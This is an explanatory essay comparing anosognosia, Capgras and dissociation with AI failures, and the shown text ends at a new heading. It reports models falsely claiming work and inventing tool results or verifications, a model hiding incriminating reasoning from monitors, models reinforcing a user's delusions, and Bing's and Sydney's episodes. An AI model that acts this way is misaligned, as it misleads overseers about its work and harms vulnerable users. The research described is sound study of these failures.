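The older explanation, that patients are defending themselves against a catastrophe, has some support. The case report summarises interviews with relatives in which Weinstein and Kahn found that patients with anosognosia had used denial more often before their illness than patients who were aware of their deficits. But relatives may remember selectively after watching someone deny a paralysed arm. If denial is a defence, it should also grow stronger when a patient feels worse. In a controlled experiment,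 *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) instead found that stroke patients became more aware of their paralysis after negative emotions were induced, but not after positive ones.

Running cold water into the left ear stimulates the balance organ there and, through it, much of the right hemisphere. When Ramachandran did this with a woman who denied that her left arm was paralysed, she said that the arm was paralysed and had been for days. After the effect wore off, she again said that both arms were fine. Other doctors have reported similar temporary recoveries, though only in small numbers of patients. Cold water carries no information about an arm, so her brain must already have held some record of the paralysis that she could not normally use.

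### Models that report work they did not do

A language model can act outside the conversation only through tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software stops it, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. If no tool is connected, nothing stops the model, and it may write a predicted result too. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often wrote both the request and a made-up result, as if it came from a database or a command line.

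In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons privately before it answers. o3 had no means of running code in these tests, but it often said that it had run some, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a large number and claimed to have tested that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, o3 blamed a copying error. Transluce suggested several causes, including that the software discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn, so the reasoning behind an earlier answer was no longer in its input when a user asked about it.

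*Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report Anthropic published in May 2026, describes, among other failures, the model claiming to be looking after code changes when it was not, and making up a verification. *"Not solved"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and inventing data in September 2026. Systematic tests show large differences between model generations.

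| Failure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer does not admit that the search tool was unavailable (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Invents something when asked to use an ability it lacks (*Honesty & Hallucinations*) | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and uses a revised version of the test. The original version, in the main part of the card, showed only a tenfold gap. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also gave misleading accounts of its work, including false reports of finished actions, four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce such accounts and left out the standard instructions that discourage them in its own products, so ordinary users should see lower rates. Part of the improvement may also come from Astra recognising that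 it was being tested. In a simulation of everyday coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol.

OpenAI classifies these failures as deception, but the tests count misleading statements without establishing what information the model was using when it made them. The model could be sincere, like a patient with anosognosia, or lying, like a contractor who bills for an inspection he skipped. *The MASK Benchmark (2025)* separated these possibilities by first recording what a model answers without pressure to say something false, then checking whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models of the time lied readily. Some misreports by models are therefore probably closer to ordinary lying than to any neurological syndrome.

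### How well models estimate their own accuracy

A speaker who misreports one action may still be a good judge of their own abilities in general. Researchers measure this with *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and success. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days sees rain on about 70 of them. For a model, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compute

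error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions as follows:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 0.10 |

Its error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.06, which is quite good. A patient who is certain of managing ten one-handed and ten two-handed tasks, but manages only the one-handed ones, has an error of 0.5. Low error alone is not enough, because a model that gave every answer 50 per cent confidence and was right half the time would have no error, yet its confidence would not show which answers to trust.

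In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could often judge whether an answer they had just proposed was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated.

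Judging whether one can finish a task is harder. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their own success on tasks. Every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. On long, multi-step tasks, several grew more overconfident as they worked. Models can also misjudge the quality of work. In a report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overrated small variations on existing research.

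A test that penalises wrong answers measures both knowledge and willingness to admit ignorance in a single score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one such test, AA-Omniscience, scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an admission of ignorance scores zero, a model could reach 54 with 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones, or with 54 right answers and 46 admissions, so one cannot tell from the score alone how much of the shortfall is due to poor self-knowledge. OpenAI's results for o3 were similarly ambiguous, because it made more claims than its predecessor o1, and so more correct ones and more false ones.

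Current models therefore have partial self-knowledge, and they judge which facts they know better than what they can do. Patients are similarly uneven, since they judged a task's difficulty correctly except when the question was about themselves. But patients are usually overconfident about one lost ability, while the models in Barkan, Black and Sourbut's tests were overconfident in general.

### A broken monitor or a missing one

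Patients with anosognosia could monitor themselves before the stroke, but it is unclear whether a language model ever could. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay (2025) objects to neurological terms in general for much the same reason that Smith and colleagues objected to "hallucination", which is that a model has no senses to go wrong. He gives Anton's syndrome as an extreme example of a brain filling in a missing sensation, and argues that nothing comparable happens when a model invents a fact. In his view, the software is doing what its makers trained it to do, and the answer is wrong.

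His argument works well against the idea that a model is sick. It is weaker for false reports of actions, because a model doesn't need senses to report its actions accurately, only a record of what happened. A model that works with tools usually has such a record, since its own requests and the replies to them are part of its input. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that its search tool was unavailable, its input normally contained the evidence. That makes it more like the patients in Fotopoulou's experiment, who had a motionless hand in front of them. But when o3 was asked about its discarded reasoning, the record was gone. A model that fills such a gap is closer to Kopelman's patient C, who had lost his memories, than to someone with anosognosia.

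Made-up tool results offer the best case for a shared mechanism. The patient's brain substitutes a prediction of movement for feedback from the arm, and the model substitutes a prediction of the tool's reply for the reply itself, then continues as if the prediction were real. The likeness is only at this general level, and the errors arise differently. A healthy brain receives feedback through nerves that carry nothing else, and a stroke interferes with its use. A model receives the tool's reply as text in the same stream as its own writing, so it has to learn to tell the two apart and can fail to do so without any damage.

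Some models seem to check their output against an earlier intention, as Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" suggested. Fotopoulou's patients likewise believed they had moved because they had intended to, although no movement had taken place. But the model's check worked normally until the experimenter interfered, and nobody has shown that the same check operates when a model reports on a long task.

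Imitation is a serious confound here. Programmers often write in online forums that they ran some code on their own laptop and it worked. A model trained on their posts can reproduce the sentence without any failure of monitoring, and o3's claim about a laptop most likely came from there. Imitation is a weaker explanation when a model does not report that its search tool was broken, since people do sometimes mention such things when they write up their work. A more likely cause is training that rewards answers that look finished, just as benchmarks reward guesses.

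Anosognosia and models' false reports are more alike in behaviour than in the conditions that produce them. Anosognosia follows brain damage, whereas intact models misreport their work when a tool is missing or a task is hard to finish. Healthy people also sometimes mistake an intention for an act, for example by remembering a plan to lock the door as having locked it, but they rarely keep insisting on it when they can see that the door is open.

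### Whether awareness can return

Cold water brings patients only a brief recovery. The 2025 treatment review found that results varied widely, with some treatments producing measurable gains in awareness and others only short-lived ones. The more promising treatments let patients find out for themselves that an intended movement had failed, or showed them a video of their attempts. The review suggests that video helps because patients can judge their performance as they would someone else's, without relying on the faulty monitor.

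Steering is the closest counterpart to cold water in a model, because it is also temporary and adds no facts about the case. *The MASK Benchmark* found that simple interventions on models' internal representations made their answers more honest. This implies that the models already had the information they needed to answer truthfully, as did the woman whose awareness returned. The causes may still differ, because the patient was not trying to mislead anyone, while some of the models may have been responding to pressure to do so.

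Asking models to be honest also helps. When researchers at Anthropic tested several methods on models that made statements contrary to what they otherwise treated as true, the most effective were prompts that encouraged honesty and further training on general examples that discouraged deception. Telling patients to be honest about their paralysis, by contrast, would achieve little. Experience of failure has mixed effects in models, as it does in patients. When Barkan, Black and Sourbut let models see their earlier failures in the same conversation, some became less overconfident and others did not.

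An outside check does not restore awareness, but it can limit the harm. A nurse who knows that a patient cannot walk will stop him from trying, whatever he says. Software can likewise compare a model's account of its work with the command log and reject any claim that has no matching entry. Checks that read the model's reasoning are less reliable, because OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

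The counterpart of the video treatment would be to give a model its own log in a new conversation, present it as somebody else's work, and ask what was done. If the model had misreported the work at first but now described it correctly, the failure would lie in how it reports on itself, not in how it reads the record. This method could not have helped o3 explain an earlier answer, because no log of its reasoning remained in the conversation. OpenAI would have had to keep that reasoning available to the model.

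## Delusions and hallucinations

A stroke patient who insists that a motionless arm has just moved holds a false belief against plain evidence. Psychiatrists call a belief of this kind a delusion if the person holds it firmly and other members of their culture do not share it. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) gives examples that range from plausible beliefs, such as that a partner is unfaithful, to the Cotard delusion, in which people say they are dead. One young woman with this delusion agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk, and that she did both, but still believed she was dead.

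Hallucinations are faults of perception and can occur without delusions, as in people who hear voices but know that nobody is speaking. Delusions can also occur without hallucinations, as when a man wrongly believes that his wife is unfaithful but sees and hears normally. A chatbot that sticks to an absurd claim when users correct it resembles a deluded patient, while speech-to-text software that writes down words nobody said looks more like a patient who hears voices.

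### The Capgras delusion

Much of the theory of delusions comes from studies of a rare one, the Capgras delusion. People with it believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know, usually a relative, and they accept that the impostor looks the same or nearly the same.

According to the leading explanation, the brain recognises faces by two routes. One identifies the person consciously, and the other produces a bodily response to people who matter. Patients with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar faces, often still have the bodily response. Their skin conducts electricity slightly better when they see someone they know, although they cannot say who it is. In 1990, Ellis and Young predicted that Capgras patients would show the reverse, recognising the face but lacking the bodily response.

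Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested the prediction on five people with the delusion, five middle-aged members of the public and five other psychiatric patients. Healthy people's skin responds more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. The people with Capgras delusion did not show this difference.

Two case studies suggest that the fault can be confined to one sense, and together they form a double dissociation between faces and voices. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe a patient, DS, who called his parents impostors when he looked at them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, report the opposite pattern in a patient whose delusion concerned voices.

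Hirstein and Ramachandran also suggest why the delusion is usually about close relatives. People expect to feel warmth when they see a parent or spouse, so they notice if it is missing, but they don't expect to feel it when they see the postman.

The evidence for the missing response comes from only a handful of patients, as *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* points out, and the explanation does not fit everyone with the delusion. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) found 34 cases in the records of a north London mental health service. Thirty patients thought that an impostor had replaced a relative or partner, but seven named other people, either as well or instead. One named the population of Great Britain. The loss of a special response to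 loved ones cannot explain a belief about strangers. Twenty-five of the 34 also had other delusions, so most did not have the isolated false belief that theorists like to discuss.

The records include the patient's reason for the belief in only 13 cases. Six patients pointed to some physical difference in the impostor, and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity. If the theory is right, most of these patients gave the wrong reason, as did the volunteers who praised the earrings in a photograph they had not chosen.

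### Why the strange experience is not enough

The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues argue that a delusion needs two faults. The first produces a strange experience that gives the delusion its content. The second impairs the ability to evaluate beliefs. In *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, they argue that this second fault must exist because some people have the first without a delusion.

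Their best evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients also lack the stronger skin response to familiar faces, but they do not think that impostors have replaced their families. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* adds that people with phantom limbs, who still feel an arm after its amputation, have equally compelling experiences but easily reject the strange explanation.

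Bayes' rule shows what the second fault has to overcome. Suppose that a man would normally put the odds that an impostor has replaced his wife at 1 to 10,000. One morning he looks at her and feels nothing, and suppose that this is 100 times likelier if she is an impostor than if she is his wife. Then

odds after the experience = (1 / 10,000) × 100 = 1 / 100,

which is a probability of about 1 per cent. He should be puzzled, and perhaps see a doctor, but he should still think that she is almost certainly his wife.

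Coltheart's group nevertheless regard the step from the experience to the belief as rational. In their version of the theory, the second fault is the patient's failure to abandon the belief when evidence against it arrives. In the example, the step would be rational only if the experience were more than 10,000 times as likely with an impostor as with his real wife. That is not absurd, since someone who has never heard of a second route for recognising faces may find it almost inconceivable that he would feel nothing on seeing his own wife.

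*The Generative Adversarial Brain* summarises an objection by Ryan McKay, who finds it odd that patients could take in the strange experience but not the contrary evidence that follows. He proposes that they give too much weight to how well an idea explains the experience and too little to how unlikely it was beforehand. The table applies this proposal to the husband, giving the starting odds full weight, half weight (by taking the square root) or none. It then adds a second event, in which the wife correctly answers a question about their honeymoon, which an impostor would be 1,000 times less likely to do.

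| Weight he gives to the starting odds | Probability of an impostor after the strange experience | Probability after her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1% | 0.001% |
| Half | 50% | 0.1% |
| None | 99% | 9% |

Neglecting the starting odds is enough to produce the belief, but one good answer from the supposed impostor then greatly weakens it. A delusion that lasts for years, through hundreds of such answers, seems to require some resistance to evidence too, as Coltheart's group propose. The patient might also explain each answer away, for instance by supposing that someone has briefed the impostor.

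### The predictive-processing account

A rival account, aimed mainly at schizophrenia, relies on a single kind of fault. It treats the brain as constantly predicting what its senses will report and correcting the prediction when it is wrong. How much it corrects depends on how far it trusts the signal. In the simplest form,

estimate = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × signal,

where *w* is the weight on the expectation, between 0 and 1. Suppose someone in a quiet room, where the sound level is 30 decibels, expects to hear speech at about 60. With *w* at 0.1, the estimate is 33 decibels and the person hears a quiet room. With *w* at 0.9, it is 57, which is close to the loudness of a voice. On this account, people hallucinate when expectation outweighs the evidence of the senses.

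The usual proposal for how delusions form is nearly the reverse. In Bortolotti and Miyazono's account, the brain puts too much trust in small mismatches that it should ignore, so trivial events seem to need an explanation. Someone might notice the colours of the doors along a street, feel that the pattern must mean something, and conclude that an unknown organisation is sending a message. They also describe a brain-scanning study in which people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy volunteers, a region of the right prefrontal cortex was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true. In people with delusions, the difference was smaller, as though correct predictions surprised them too.

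Once someone has formed a delusion, it could become an expectation that outweighs later evidence. That would explain its persistence without a second fault, but not why patients with ventromedial damage never form the belief. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that this account conflicts with the two-factor theory less than it seems to, because the two describe the brain at different levels.

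Language models also have to weigh expectations from training against evidence in the conversation. They can go wrong in both directions.

### A wrong year and a blue blazer

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, a film released two months earlier. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user disagreed, it suggested that the user's phone had the wrong date, and later called the user confused and rude.

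The first mistake is easy to understand, because a model's training text stops at some date, and without a reliable clock, a model that has read little or nothing from 2023 will tend to assume an earlier year. The insistence that followed is more like a delusion, because the chatbot explained the evidence away. However, a model's earlier replies are part of its input, and text in which a speaker has insisted on something three times usually continues with the speaker insisting again, so the quarrel could have resulted from ordinary prediction. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, saying that long ones could confuse the model.

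Anthropic published a stranger case in June 2025. One of its Claude models had run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. At the end of March, Claude described a conversation about restocking with a person who did not exist. The next morning, 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent messages to the company's security staff. The episode ended after Claude concluded that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security staff told it this, but the meeting never happened. Anthropic said it did not know exactly why the episode began or how Claude recovered.

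The invented meeting resembles P.S.'s explanation of the shovel, since it made sense of behaviour whose cause Claude could not access. The claim about the blazer was probably imitation. Shopkeepers write about deliveries and meetings, and nearly all of them are human, so a model that has spent weeks writing a shopkeeper's messages may begin to describe itself as a typical shopkeeper. Claude evidently had the information that it was a language model, since it normally describes itself that way, but it did not use that information to reject an implausible sentence. This sounds like Coltheart's second fault. Nothing in the case corresponds to the first fault, because Claude could write that it would wear a blazer without any strange experience of having a body.

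Unlike delusions, such claims may not persist into a new conversation. A Capgras patient who goes to bed believing that his wife is an impostor will normally still believe it in the morning, because whatever sustains the belief is in his brain. A model starts a new conversation with the same weights but none of the old text. Bing might have guessed the wrong year again, because the gap in its training remained, but it would have had no record of the quarrel.

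Some false claims persist from one conversation to the next, but they tend to be ordinary errors, such as a wrong birthplace, that the training text supports. The Capgras patient's belief persists although nearly everything he knows contradicts it. The shop episode lasted only about a day. A closer counterpart to Capgras would be a model that claimed to own a blazer in one new conversation after another, with nothing in its instructions or training to suggest it.

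### Models drawn into a user's delusion

The clearest evidence of how a conversation can change a model's claims comes from research on users who have delusions. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* ("madness of two") when one person takes on a delusion from another, usually someone they live with. The traditional treatment is to separate them, which sometimes weakens the belief in the person who took it on. Several researchers now describe a "technological *folie à deux*", in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's statements.

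The user's illness and the model's behaviour need separate descriptions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reported cases are mostly delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations and disordered thought typical of primary psychotic disorders. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill anyway. A model that agrees with everything a deluded person says could do harm without being deluded itself, as a friend could.

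Nicholls and colleagues based their experiment on one long conversation from September 2025, in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant replied. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation he can edit, and the model took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models the whole conversation, its first 50 turns, or none of it, followed by a test message, such as Lee asking about hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting help.

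| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose, risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. When Lee asked about consciousness in a fresh conversation, the model denied being conscious. After the full history, it called itself "an emergent mind". The same weights produced both answers, so a deployed model can deny being conscious to one user and claim it to another at the same time. A patient's conviction cannot be switched on and off in this way, and in an ordinary *folie à deux*, the second person keeps the belief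 after leaving the room.

The same history made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant more cautious, because they treated it as evidence that Lee was unwell. GPT-5.2 quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was still certain of and called it a warning sign. Gemini 3 Pro often tried to limit the harm while going along with the delusion. It urged Lee to keep taking his medication so that he could go on cataloguing faults in the simulation. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, it described quite accurately how it had reinforced the delusions. It evidently had the knowledge to recognise an illness but did not use it while the conversation stayed within Lee's delusion.

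When asked to judge the same conversation, GPT-4o defended the replies as an effort to support Lee's mental well-being. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for going along with his metaphors. GPT-5.0 Instant had written the replies, so both models, like Johansson and Hall's volunteers, accounted for choices they had not made. However, the input format did not show that the replies came from another model.

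The experiment usually collected only one reply to each message, and Lee was a fictional character, so the exact scores mean less than the gap between the two groups of models. Companies have since released successors to all five models.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied a slower decline. They sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to fifteen models. The imaginary user is at first stressed and asks about online privacy, then gradually becomes convinced that someone is targeting him. Four psychology students rated how each model interpreted his state each day. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described it in clinical terms on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, though GPT-5.1 Instant did not do so consistently until day 21. Six models, including GPT-4o, first did so between days 21 and 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3,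 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

Models that recognised the illness early did not always respond well. Sterna and colleagues think Haiku 4.5 treated ordinary worry as illness too soon and told the user to stop talking to it before it had offered much help. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the illness but never advised him to step away from the chatbot, which had by then become part of his delusion. The user's messages followed a fixed script regardless of the models' replies, and each model had only one conversation.

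Claude Sonnet 4's result is surprising because it did best of the eight models in an earlier study. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used scripted conversations of only 12 turns and scored each model from 0 to 2 on how far it confirmed the user's delusion. The average was 0.91, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.26. Half of these scripts state the delusion openly, whereas the 30-day user approaches his gradually. Models in the earlier study also did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. A model may therefore reject a bizarre claim that is stated outright but accept the same claim when the user introduces it gradually over 30 days.

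*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Every model tested gave fewer delusional replies than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but few avoided any of the troubling behaviours entirely. Part of the improvement is a selection effect, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did better on the replay. The newer GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often as it received more of the earlier conversation.

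In GPT-4o, the conversation outweighed what training had taught the model about itself. This is the reverse of Bing's failure, in which an expectation from training outweighed what the user said. Nicholls and colleagues note that models generally give more weight to relevant material as it accumulates, which is also how they learn a new task from examples in a conversation. The same ability may therefore let a deluded user convince a model that reality is a simulation.

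### Voices and invented words

De Boer and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for speech-to-text systems. They compare voice-hearing with errors in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, which sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. They cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which 38 per cent of the invented passages contained explicit harm. Violence or death appeared in 19 per cent of the invented passages, and the other harmful ones contained sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes. Most transcribed speech contains no invented passages.

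The voices that people hear are often abusive or threatening, like some of the sentences Whisper invents, and they repeat themselves, as Whisper does when it loops over a word or phrase. Bilingual people may hear voices in either language, and Whisper sometimes writes in another language when the user has specified English. These similarities in content are weak evidence of a shared cause, because a voice often reflects the person's own worries, whereas de Boer and colleagues trace Whisper's violent sentences to regularities in its training data.

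The conditions that make hallucinations more likely match better. Whisper invents more when there is silence or the speaker articulates poorly, and people who hear voices are more likely than others to find words in ambiguous sounds. Each decibel of hearing loss in the better ear multiplies the odds of hallucinating by 1.02. If that holds across the range, a loss of 30 decibels multiplies the odds by about 1.8 (1.02<sup>30</sup>). In both people and software, expectation has more influence when the signal is weak, as the weighted estimate predicts.

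De Boer and colleagues regard this as only a similarity in function. Whisper does not carry out the weighting described by predictive-processing theories. A healthy brain marks its inner speech as its own, and according to one common theory, people hear voices when this marking fails and their own words seem to come from someone else. Whisper has no inner speech to mislabel, and it turns silence into a likely sentence because it has learned to produce likely sentences.

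A clearer signal ought to help in both cases. Engineers can filter out noise or stop the software from transcribing silence. Hallucinations are statistically linked to hearing loss, so treating poor hearing might reduce some people's hallucinations, although the link does not prove this. The other treatments have looser counterparts in software. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to ask whether other people hear the voice too, and a second transcription system can similarly check the first.

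### Where the comparison with delusions fails

Bing and the shop-running Claude behaved like deluded patients within a single episode. They made absurd claims, met objections with new explanations and did not back down easily. Claude also acted on its claim by writing to security, which patients do not always do. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention a man who said that the nurses wanted to poison him but ate the food they brought. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that delusions are not really beliefs. Models and patients can still be compared by how their claims change in response to evidence and whether the claims affect what they do next, without deciding whether either believes them.

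Delusions accompany schizophrenia, dementia, mood disorders and brain injury, whereas all these models were working as their makers had built them. Healthy people also hold on to superstitions, prejudices and favourite scientific theories against the evidence, so stubbornness alone does not indicate a disorder. But they do not normally come to believe within a few hours that they have a different body. The shop episode is therefore one of the better examples of a bizarre failure with no close counterpart in healthy people, although it has a likely and ordinary explanation, that the model was imitating human shopkeepers.

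The two-factor theory suggests that the mechanisms in patients and models are partly similar. Models often have the information that would refute a claim and do not use it, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it learned that the conversation was a test. But in Capgras patients, researchers have measured a missing bodily response that explains the content of the belief. In a model, the content seems to come from the user, from earlier replies or from typical human writing.

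Human and model delusions differ most clearly in their remedies. According to their medical records, 31 of Currell's 34 patients were prescribed antipsychotics. A new conversation would not be expected to cure such patients, whereas it usually removes a model's delusional claim. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that, within a conversation, adjusting a model's replies in response to signs of delusion in the user's messages substantially reduced the drift towards delusional language.

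Starting a new conversation helps less if the model keeps a memory. Several companies now let their assistants store personal details from one conversation for use in later ones, and a model that works for weeks may keep its own notes, as the shop-running Claude did. If a false claim enters that record, the next conversation begins with it. Moore and colleagues warn that because their replays left out such memory, their figures may understate how often some chatbots behave this way with real users.

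## Dissociation and shifts of persona

In Nicholls and colleagues' long conversation, the chatbot accepted the user's delusion and also took the name Anima and a new self-description. This change resembles dissociation in the psychiatric sense, a disruption of a person's memory, identity or sense of self, more than it resembles a delusion. Chatbots have shown such changes of character since at least 2023, and researchers can now measure some of them inside the model.

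### Three dissociative conditions and a dispute

People with *depersonalisation* feel detached from themselves, as if watching their own actions from outside. Many also have *derealisation*, in which the surroundings seem unreal. They know these are only feelings. A man with derealisation may find his wife unreal without concluding, as a Capgras patient would, that an impostor has replaced her.

In *dissociative amnesia*, a person loses memories of their own life, often of stressful or traumatic events, to a degree that neither ordinary forgetting nor brain damage explains. Unlike H.M., these patients can usually still learn new things, and the lost memories sometimes return.

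A person with *dissociative identity disorder*, formerly called multiple personality disorder, has two or more distinct identities that take turns controlling behaviour. The identities may differ in name, age and manner, and the person has gaps in memory for everyday events or personal information.

Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about where these identities come from. According to the trauma account, a child who cannot escape repeated abuse copes by walling off parts of their experience, and the parts develop separately. Most patients report severe childhood abuse. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos argued in the 1990s that patients instead learn the role from therapists who expect hidden identities and from popular stories that show how such a person behaves. Diagnoses were rare before *Sybil*, a 1973 book and later a television film about a woman with sixteen personalities, and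 then rose steeply in North America. Supporters of the trauma account reply that doctors find more cases of any condition once they know to look for it.

Spanos thought that someone can take on a role so fully that the changes feel involuntary, and he did not think that most patients were faking.

Two studies from 2012 support different sides. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues showed patients personal details from one identity while another identity, which claimed not to know those details, was in control. The patients' reaction times showed that they recognised the details, so their amnesia was less complete than it seemed to them. Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned patients in two identity states and compared them with healthy people acting out two identities. The actors, even those prone to fantasy, did not reproduce the patients' patterns of brain activity and bodily arousal. This is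 good evidence against deliberate faking but weaker evidence against Spanos's view, because a short performance in a scanner is a poor comparison for a role someone has lived for years.

### A slow rhythm in the brain

Detachment, at least, can occur without suggestion. The anaesthetic ketamine makes people feel detached from themselves at doses too low to put them to sleep. In *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in mice.

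Mice cannot describe how they feel, so the researchers watched how they reacted to a hot surface. A mouse normally flicks its paw away by reflex and then licks it. Under ketamine, the mice still flicked their paws but licked them much less, which suggests they detected the heat without being bothered by it. While the mice were on ketamine, cells in the retrosplenial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain, also began to fire together one to three times a second.

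The researchers then used light to drive that rhythm in mice given no ketamine, and these mice behaved the same way. According to *The evolutionary origin of near-death experiences*, they also did not try to escape when hung by the tail, though they still responded to pain. Propofol and LSD, which alter consciousness in other ways, did not produce the rhythm.

The human evidence in the 2020 study came from one patient with epilepsy, who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. A similar rhythm appeared in the corresponding region, the posteromedial cortex, before seizures, when the patient felt dissociated. *Targeting Affective Mood Disorders With Ketamine to Prevent Chronic Postsurgical Pain* reports that the patient spoke of listening to two parts of the brain. Brief electrical stimulation of the region also brought on dissociative experiences.

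Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021), in *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, doubted that the rhythm caused dissociation. The mice needed a dose equivalent to 2 to 3 milligrams per kilogram in a person, whereas less than 1 is usually enough to make people dissociate, so the rhythm might reflect a partial loss of consciousness. The original researchers had also stimulated the patient's brain at 50 cycles a second, far faster than the rhythm itself.

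Tian, Lewis and colleagues (2023) partly answered the objection about dose in *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol*. They gave ten epilepsy patients 0.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram and found a stronger rhythm of about three cycles a second in the posteromedial cortex. The rhythm also grew stronger in part of the frontal lobe, and adding propofol strengthened it further in most regions. Since propofol is not known for making people feel detached, the rhythm is probably not a specific sign of dissociation.

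Even if the rhythm causes detachment, nobody has shown that it creates separate identities. Spanos and supporters of the trauma account could both accept all the results of these experiments.

### Sydney

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023 to early users, who soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney, and began using that name for the moody character that appeared in some long conversations. Kevin Roose, a reporter for *The New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychiatrist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot said it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. Later it declared its love for him and kept returning to the subject, although he tried to change it.

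Asking a model about its shadow self encourages it to confess to one, and novels and films are full of machines that want to be free, so a sceptic could say that the model was playing a role Roose had prompted. Others thought he had uncovered what the model was like beneath its training. Nobody outside the companies could examine the model's internal activity, so both sides had to argue from the transcript.

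### Measuring how far a model is from its usual character

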